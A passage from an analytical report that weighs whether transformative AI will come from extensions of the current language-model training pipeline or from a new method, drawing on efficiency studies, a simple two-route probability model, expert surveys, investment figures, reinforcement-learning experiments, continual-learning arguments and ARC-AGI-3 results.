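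The extrapolation is very long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters and frontier models in 2023 had hundreds of billions or more. They also found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap with transformers. But the transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the gain even when they raised or lowered the estimated difference in scaling by 25%. The finding has influenced economic models of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts it and points out that if good algorithms need scale, automated researchers could invent much better ones and still have to wait for the compute to use them.

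Progress since the transformer looks different. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han paired public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained models using the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were small too, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for large ones. They also think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

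Byrnes reaches a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps a tenfold gain on top of the transformer itself. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests the 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models.

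A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes had left RLHF and RLVR out of the efficiency gains. A small model trained with them can match a much larger one trained without them, so they save compute, as a better architecture does. This seems right. Gundlach and colleagues, who also leave out post-training, cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If so, one extension of the pipeline gained about as much as Byrnes credits to all the changes to the learning algorithm since 2018. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes post-training, finds that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, when nobody replaced the underlying method.

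Other fields show that fast progress doesn't require large jumps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes Katja Grace's 2013 study of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. But her data on Go ended three years before AlphaGo, so a smooth record doesn't rule out a later jump.

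The efficiency studies therefore support two different expectations. A new architecture can improve efficiency more than years of refinement, so it is plausible that a much better method is still undiscovered. But the only such change Gundlach and colleagues found in eleven years kept the same training objective and still used human text, and the largest gains since then have come from extending existing methods.

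### Would somebody already have found a better method?

One objection to the idea that a much better AI method exists is that somebody would already have found it, since companies spend billions of dollars on AI research and such a method would be worth a fortune. Byrnes, who expects such a method, associates this objection with Christiano and answers it in *Foom & Doom 1*. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value that people could have made many years earlier are rare, but he gives some examples: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

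Suitcases and baseball bats are weak evidence, because nobody was spending billions to improve them. Byrnes has better examples of problems that resisted a serious search. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a long-standing prize of a million dollars. Experts on causal inference were confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a framework that is simple in hindsight. But all of these examples are successes or famous problems, so they don't show how often a field contains a large discovery that everyone has missed.

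Byrnes puts most weight on the human brain. The cortex, in his view, is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and its design has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome. Yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets without a change of design. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. I find it hard to

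 dispute this as an argument that such an algorithm exists, but it gives no date for the discovery. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars looking, as Byrnes himself points out. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away and stresses how unsure he is.

Most of the money goes into the pipeline, not into looking for alternatives as the objection assumes. Alexander expects laboratories to avoid the risk of a new paradigm as long as scaling keeps working. Commercial incentives can hold back even extensions of the pipeline. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that continual learning is unattractive while developers replace their models every few months, because a customer's copy would lose what it had learned at each upgrade. Byrnes says that a method without imitative pretraining would attract little attention or revenue until it could do things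 language models can't, and language models can already do a lot.

Scale also makes a better method harder to recognise. Researchers usually test ideas on small models first, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea that would help at large scale may show only modest benefits in those tests, or even seem harmful. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. A better method may therefore already exist in a paper whose small experiments gave unimpressive results. These points weaken the objection considerably for ideas that need a large, expensive test, but less for ideas that would show their value on a few chips, since thousands of academics can afford to try those.

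### Two routes to transformative AI

The chance that a new method appears is higher than the chance that it produces the first transformative AI, because the pipeline may do so first. A simple model with two routes and invented inputs shows how the two chances are related.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the pipeline, with extensions, can produce transformative AI at all. If it can, it does so at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years. Some other method produces transformative AI at a rate of 0.05 a year, an average wait of twenty years, whether or not the pipeline can. If the pipeline can produce transformative AI, it does so first with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. Multiplying by the 60% chance that it can gives a 48% chance that transformative AI first comes from the pipeline.

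That figure changes once we know when transformative AI arrived. Within the first five years the pipeline gets there first in about 34% of all cases and another method in about 17%, so the pipeline accounts for roughly 66% of these early arrivals. It accounts for only 28% of the later ones. For an arrival exactly $t$ years from now, its share is

$$\frac{0.12}{0.15 + 0.02\,e^{0.2t}}$$

which is 71% today, 59% after five years, 40% after ten and 10% after twenty.

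Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), an essay mainly about the danger of an AI takeover, describes a training method close to the current pipeline, with an added stage in which the network learns to imitate what people do on computers. Cotra chose this method because it needed very little innovation, and she remarked that the sooner transformative AI comes, the more likely it is to be made in roughly this way. She didn't think it was the most likely route overall. She expected that the first transformative systems would probably have learned for years on the job, which would be degree 2 on this report's scale.

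In the model, her remark holds because we are unsure whether the pipeline can suffice. If it can, transformative AI probably comes soon, so each year without transformative AI is evidence that the pipeline can't suffice. The probability that it can falls from 60% to 36% after five such years, and to 17% after ten. If we were certain from the start that the pipeline could suffice, its share would be 80% at every date. The model's constant rates leave out a second reason her remark holds, which is that a method nobody has invented yet takes time to invent and develop.

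The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Pipeline first, overall | Arrivals within five years | Later arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 66% | 28% |
| Chance that the pipeline can suffice is 30% | 24% | 46% | 11% |
| Other methods arrive at 0.11 a year | 39% | 48% | 23% |
| Other methods arrive at 0.15 a year, but only if the pipeline can't suffice | 48% | 54% | 38% |

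Lindy's law gives a nine-year-old method an initial replacement rate of one in nine per year, or about 0.11. Using that rate here favors other methods, because it assumes that every advance as large as the transformer leads straight to transformative AI by a new route. Even so, the pipeline accounts for nearly half of the early arrivals.

The last row assumes that laboratories behave as Alexander describes. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the alternatives they already have, before progress resumes. Other methods would therefore arrive faster in the cases where the pipeline fails. The pipeline's overall chance stays at 48%, but the date when transformative AI arrives becomes weaker evidence about which method produced it. If other methods arrived at a rate of 0.25 a year after a stall, transformative AI would come equally soon whether or not the pipeline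 could produce it, and Cotra's remark would no longer hold in the model.

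## What researchers, forecasters and investors expect

The two-route model in the last section used an invented 60% chance that the pipeline, with extensions, can produce transformative AI. Asking experts could give a better estimate. Researchers have often surveyed AI experts about when human-level AI will arrive, but rarely about how developers will train it.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, published the survey that comes closest to addressing this question (AAAI, 2025). About 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

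That wording lets people with very different expectations give the same answer. Someone who expects developers to reach AGI by adding continual learning to a pretrained language model could answer "very unlikely", because continual learning is more than scaling. So could someone who thinks pretraining on human text is a dead end. These two people disagree about whether the base will come from human writing, which matters a lot for arguments about risk. The 76% doesn't show how many of the doubters expect extensions to the current pipeline and how many expect a replacement, so it can't be used in place of the invented 60%, which was about the pipeline with its extensions.

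Press coverage made the result sound more specific than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% had doubts about scaling up large language models in particular. Fortune (2025) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saying that "just scaling up LLMs" won't produce human-level AI, and added that most academics seemed to back him. But LeCun wants to replace the base, and we can't tell from the survey how many respondents agree that it should be replaced.

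The result fits the position of Genewein and colleagues just as well, and it gives some support to their claim of broad agreement that the current pipeline needs additions. It isn't evidence for or against their view that paradigm shifts are likely once extensions reach their limits.

Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Probably few had first-hand experience of a frontier training run. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may reflect only the views of people who wanted to answer questions about AGI.

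Self-selection of this kind probably also affected AAAI's finding that 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the "vast majority" of members as saying that neural networks alone won't be enough. But if the 61.8% covers only those who answered the reasoning questions, it represents about 160 people, a third of the sample. "Half symbolic" is also unclear, since a language model that writes programs and checks its proofs with formal software might qualify without any change to its training.

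All respondents answered by early 2025, before most of the shift to RL in interactive environments. Models have improved a good deal since then, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

### Surveys about dates

Respondents to the better-known surveys give dates, which are little evidence of what training method they expect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these surveys for RAND, an American policy research organisation, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. A researcher who expects language models to reach that point in 2047 would give the same answer as one who expects an entirely new method to reach it then.

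Experts named much the same decades for the arrival of advanced AI before and after the leading method changed completely. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Its results first appeared in 2014, four years before the first GPT. In June 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put AGI at 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The samples and definitions differ, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

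Answers in the 2023 survey also depended heavily on wording. The same population of researchers gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform humans at every task. A different phrase for "current AI approaches" could plausibly have changed the AAAI figure substantially too.

The institute's expert panel is more useful here because its members explain their forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower.

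Part of that disagreement was about method. Most panellists with high forecasts thought incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially with proof-checking tools and human collaborators. Those with low forecasts often argued that the language-model paradigm fundamentally couldn't do it. Cotra's remark similarly linked early dates to the existing method.

A recent result may already weaken the pessimists' argument. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent results from AI, an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the prize problems. If mathematicians accept the proof, it will be hard to maintain that current methods can't contribute at this level. But OpenAI hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't check how far its training departs from the usual pipeline.

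Limiting respondents to a fixed set of answers can also distort survey results. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a question that made panellists choose only among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. A question about how transformative AI will be trained would need more options than "scaling works" and "scaling doesn't". Panellists could instead estimate the probability that the first transformative AI will have a base pretrained on human data, and separately the probability that its weights will keep changing after release.

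### A wager on the transformer

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush, who now works on Cursor's Composer models, bet that it won't.

With less than three months left, Frankle looks likely to win the wager. DeepSeek-V4 is a transformer, and Kimi K3, a hybrid, still uses some full attention. Hybrids are the main source of doubt about the outcome. One commenter on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market that mirrors the wager, brought up Jamba, an earlier hybrid.

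The Manifold market's probability for Frankle's side was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) were more confident about nearly the same question. Their estimate rose from 72% in October 2024 to 90% in February 2025 and 98% in late 2025, with at most 19 people taking part. The wager's term, "transformer-like", is looser, so Frankle's side should be more likely to win than the Metaculus question is to resolve positively. The lower price on Manifold may therefore have more to do with how the market works than with doubts about transformers. Sarma and colleagues point out that traders have little reason to correct a price when their stake is tied up for a long time.

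Either outcome would be weak evidence about how training will change. Rush would win if a Mamba model took the lead, but that could still be only a degree 1 change. Training could also change a great deal while transformers stay ahead. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to largely abandon the search for new architectures and work on RL methods instead.

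Manifold also has a market on whether transformers will be the last technology that AGI needs. Under its draft criteria, the market resolves "no" if further architectural innovations or algorithmic breakthroughs turn out to be essential. This has the same problem as the AAAI question, since a strict judge could count RLVR as such a breakthrough, while a lenient one could dismiss continual learning as a refinement.

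### RAND's three archetypes

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three archetypes. They mostly use AGI to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The last column shows where each position falls on the four-degree scale from the opening section.

| Position | When AGI arrives | Likely change in training |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Degree 1, perhaps 2 |
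| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Mostly degrees 1 and 2 |
| Paradigm shift advocate, skeptical end | 2050s or later | Degree 3 or 4 |
| Economic skeptic | Varies, but economic transformation comes in the 2040s or later | Any |

RAND's second group, labelled "paradigm shift", includes people who think a few targeted improvements to existing deep learning will be enough. Most of those improvements would be what this report calls extensions of the pipeline, and scaling maximalists expect incremental improvements too. The main disagreement about training is therefore within the second group, between people who would add to the pipeline and people who would start again from a different base.

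Sarma and colleagues call these archetypes ideal types and don't estimate how many experts fit each one. They also disclose that language models wrote most of the first draft, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. The archetypes are a useful summary of the positions, but they don't show how well supported each one is.

According to RAND, experts disagree about whether scaling will keep producing gains and whether those gains will add up to general intelligence. Optimists point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude and see no principled reason for them to fail. Doubters think today's systems lack basic capacities, such as causal reasoning, that more scale won't provide.

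A stronger version of the doubt is that current systems also can't invent the method that would overcome their limits. If so, people would have to make the next breakthrough themselves. Alexander's case for an early shift would then be weaker, because it relies partly on AI systems adding to the research effort.

Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. Both sides predict that such runs will improve benchmark scores, so the test is whether the models also handle unfamiliar tasks and long chains of steps reliably. Even a clear success would be better evidence for an extended pipeline than for scaling alone, as is the benchmark trend so far.

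### What seven prominent researchers expect

Of the best-known researchers, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, comes closest to expecting the present method to be enough. Sarma and colleagues report that in January 2026 he predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. His main reason is that models good at coding and research help build their successors. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that this process "is starting to happen across the industry".

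Others expect today's training methods to need additions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs as well as scaling, and has named continual learning among the missing abilities. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that today's agents have too many gaps to work like a human employee, including that they don't retain what they learn. Ilya Sutskever said in his November 2025 interview that current methods would keep improving but wouldn't be enough, because models generalise much worse than people do. He hasn't disclosed what he would do instead.

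LeCun and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to build AI on something other than language models. LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, since they don't learn how the world works by observing it. In 2024 he had expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Sutton objects that language models imitate people when they should be learning from the consequences of their own actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods because he thinks networks alone are unreliable in unfamiliar cases. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. His hybrid could extend language models or replace them, depending on how much of the language model it kept.

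Only two of the seven clearly expect somebody to replace the base, but the seven aren't a representative sample. Journalists seek them out partly because they hold firm and quotable views. Most of them also have something to gain. Amodei and Hassabis run organisations that sell what the pipeline produces, and LeCun and Sutskever have founded companies that need investors to believe another approach is possible. Hassabis's doubts that scaling is enough go against his own interest, so they deserve somewhat more weight than the same doubts from a rival with another method to sell.

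### Where the money goes

Investors show what they expect by what they fund. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Sarma and colleagues treat such spending as an implicit forecast. For comparison, they cite Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in rule-based AI, which received about $500 million over a decade.

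They also give reasons for caution. The boldest predictions often come from the companies that invest the most, so the predictions and the investment aren't independent. A company may also spend because it fears a competitor getting there first, or because it has few other attractive uses for its cash. And the same chips can serve today's customers and train a network that never sees human text, so much of the $725 billion is a bet on demand for AI in general, not on one training method.

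Companies pursuing other ideas have raised far less. According to press reports, Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2026, and AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence had raised about $1 billion each. LeCun founded AMI Labs to build models that learn how the world works by observation. At Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, wants to train AI through its own experience. The three companies' combined funding is less than 1% of what the four large companies plan to spend in one year. Safe Superintelligence hasn't published its method, so its funding is evidence of confidence in Sutskever but may not be a bet against pretraining.

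That 1% is a poor guide to the odds of a replacement, because scaling a proven method takes huge sums, while a company still looking for a method couldn't usefully spend $100 billion. The billion-dollar rounds don't imply high odds either. If success would make a company worth $1 trillion, an investor who buys in at a $5 billion valuation breaks even on average if the chance of success is 0.5%, ignoring delay and dilution. Someone could therefore back Silver or LeCun while thinking it very likely that the pipeline will get to transformative AI first.

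The amount that large laboratories spend on trying to replace their own training method would be more informative, but they don't publish it. They have the researchers and chips to look for a replacement, and they would lose the most by missing one.

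## Arguments that language-model training has a ceiling, and the experiments that test them

People who doubt that the pipeline can produce transformative AI usually give one of four reasons: that imitation can't go beyond what people already know, that frozen weights prevent lasting learning, that predicting text doesn't teach a model how the world works, or that the human brain shows that a much better learning algorithm exists. The evidence is best on imitation, because researchers can compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

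### Imitation and human knowledge

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes attributes nearly all the power of language models to imitating human text. He thinks imitation produces impressive abilities quickly but has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. AlphaZero had no such ceiling and soon passed the human level. Children can also go beyond the language they are exposed to, and those who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes expects that a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any.

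The ceiling can't be the level of any one person, though. Suppose 60% of club chess players find the best move in some position, and the rest split among several worse ones. A model that learns these proportions and always plays the most common move will play the best move every time. It can also combine knowledge that no one person has all of. But if every club player overlooks a move, imitation doesn't train the model to play it.

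The usual reply is that RLVR can take a model past this point, because it rewards any answer that passes the check, even one that a person would not have written. But RLVR can only reward answers that the model already produces, which leaves open whether it gives the model abilities that its base lacked.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

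$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a large $k$ reveals abilities that a single attempt would nearly always miss.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It tested models of up to 32 billion parameters in mathematics, and smaller models in programming and questions about images. The RLVR versions did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RLVR version did.

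RL can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 1%, and RL raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. The average success rate on the first attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 96% to 50%. In one of the real training runs, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

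Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In programming, it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

Other researchers have found signs of the same thing inside the models. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found that when an RL-trained model chooses a different token from its base model, the new token was usually already among the base model's top candidates. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. However, the same paper found that longer RL training added a modest amount of reasoning ability.

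Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 saved stages of RLVR. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state was about equally good at detecting arithmetic mistakes throughout. They conclude that RLVR changes which answer the model gives first but not the reasoning behind it. Unlike in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. That is a difference of three problems out of 128, so it is weak evidence for either side.

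In a more controlled experiment, the results of RL depended on which methods the model already knew. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, invented arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers. They taught versions of a small model to work forward from the start of a problem, backward from its result, or either way at random, then used RL on longer problems. Models that knew one method got stuck at about 60% (forward) or 50% (backward). Those that knew both reached at least 95%, because RL taught them which method suited which problem. No single-method model discovered the other method, although the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and used only 1,024 practice problems.

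The best evidence on the other side comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used puzzles in which the model writes a program for a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tape. The programming language was new, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR also failed, because every attempt earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the model for each test its program passed. When this soon stopped helping, with full solutions still below 1%, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model made little progress for about 450 steps, then found the key strategy, and its success rate climbed to nearly 100%.

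The model solved none of the 100 puzzles in 128 attempts at each, which suggests an average success rate below about one in 4,000. The ability may have been there all along at a tiny probability, but a model with a success rate that low can't solve the puzzles for any practical purpose.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build complex abilities by making simple steps more reliable. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. RL has only made the steps the model already knew more reliable, but the model can now do a task it effectively couldn't do before.

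*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found a large effect of this sort. A model fine-tuned on chains of three operations solved about 5% of unseen four-operation chains. RL on single operations raised this to 14.8%, while RL on compound chains, which gave the model practice at combining operations, raised it to 42.6%.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the most convincing way to reconcile the two sides. They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations, and RL on problems in that range didn't increase what the model could solve within 128 attempts (pass@128). RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could already solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on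 problems beyond the pretraining range by up to 42 points. If the RL problems were much harder, the gains disappeared. RL also couldn't extend the model's skills to a type of story problem that made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but 1% was enough.

This would explain the result of Yue and colleagues, who mostly used types of mathematics and programming that pretraining covers thoroughly. It also suggests that a model could improve a lot if each round of RL made slightly harder problems solvable. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried three such rounds and raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. But each round included a teacher's worked solutions to problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the new ideas came from outside the model.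 A frontier model has no stronger teacher, so it would have to rely on partial credit, easier versions of hard problems, or people.

RL may also be better at extending and combining methods than at replacing them. After training on simulations of bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues' models could handle harder cases and new combinations, but still did badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. All these models were small, and the RL runs were tiny compared with frontier runs. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with enough RL would beat its base model at large $k$.

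### Open problems in mathematics

Proving something no mathematician has proved is a more direct test of the ceiling. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model that produced its claimed Navier–Stokes proof. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The Next Web reported that the collection includes a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

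Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, have also risen quickly. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier had gone from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6%, on a corrected version of the set. These scores are weaker evidence against a ceiling at human knowledge, because the problems' authors already knew most of the answers.

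If even a few dozen of the 722 results are correct and new, existing human knowledge isn't literally the limit. Byrnes could still defend a narrower claim. In a discussion of his 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't come up with useful new conceptual frames. Inventing the matrix, for example, is a different achievement from proving a theorem about matrices. It isn't yet clear whether any of the 722 manuscripts introduces a new conceptual frame.

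Mathematics is also unusually well suited to RLVR, because software can check a proof, while no comparable check exists for a business plan or a theory of history. As with the Navier–Stokes result, outsiders can't tell whether the model's training followed the usual pipeline.

### Learning with frozen weights

In the same post, Byrnes makes a separate argument about learning after training. He imagines a language model trained on text with linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. He predicts that if this model were given several textbooks on the subject, it would still fail on difficult questions that the books don't answer, however long it thought.

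Byrnes bases his argument on the structure of a transformer, which processes the text through a fixed number of layers, in order, for each new token. To understand eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks there aren't enough layers to build all of this from nothing. A result from a late layer can return to an earlier layer only as written text. For the next token, the model has to interpret the textbooks again with the same weights, along with any notes it has written. A student's brain changes as she reads the same books, so after some weeks she can easily understand a sentence that once meant nothing to her.

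A commenter on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* replied that writing gets around the limit on depth. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can perform up to about $TL$ sequential steps. RL could teach it to write explanations that its own early layers can grasp quickly when it reads them back. But everything has to pass through the written tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 17 bits, whereas each layer works with thousands of numbers. The commenter accepted that today's models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient. They also thought that automating AI research might not require it, because pretraining already covers the concepts most such research uses.

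Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote. The closest test may be one in Google's *Gemini 1.5* report (2024). Given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. That seems to count against Byrnes. But Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) later found that nearly all the benefit of such a book came from its example translations rather than its explanations of grammar. This fits Byrnes's view better, although the models in both studies are now old.

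His argument is only that a network with frozen weights can't learn to imitate a learner whose weights change. He treats it as a separate question whether adding a procedure for updating the weights would work. A language model with such a procedure would be degree 2 on the scale in the opening section, so the argument by itself supports extending the pipeline rather than replacing it.

Researchers are already trying to build one. Another commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA, a method from the company Sakana AI in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small change to the language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't think this is full continual learning. All such methods have a known problem called catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

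In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a larger change, in which AI learns mainly from its own experience and its rewards come from the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more through RL. AlphaProof shows how much a system can learn from experience when its results can be checked reliably. But because it began with human data, it is as good an example of extending today's training pipeline as of replacing it.

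Developers may be able to do without weight updates for many purposes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, which means deciding what text the model reads. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this approach quite useful during 2026 and 2027. It also shows that notes can distract a model. When an irrelevant note about apples was in the context, Claude ignored it, but Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. Frequent retraining is another substitute, since each new model can learn from what people did with the last one, but a given lesson may then take months to reach the weights.

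According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that the next few years wouldn't solve. Sutskever agreed, but Dario Amodei was more hopeful.

Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a model learns on the job, because they erase its experience after every task. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures a model's initial ability separately from its improvement. A model that scores 80% on both its first task and its hundredth has learned nothing on the job, while one that goes from 40% to 70% has learned a lot, even though its final score is lower. The benchmark then changes the environment to test whether the improvement persists.

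### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, provides evidence on how well AI systems learn without weight updates. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what happens. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

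*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the foundation used two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model, keeps the game's history and carries out the model's moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which used context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

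Only the 62.7% score is fair for comparing Astra with other companies' models, though the 99.9% score better shows what it can do with good supporting software. Both runs used the same model, so the 37-point gap suggests that many of its failures on the Standard harness came from handling a long history badly rather than from being unable to work out the games.

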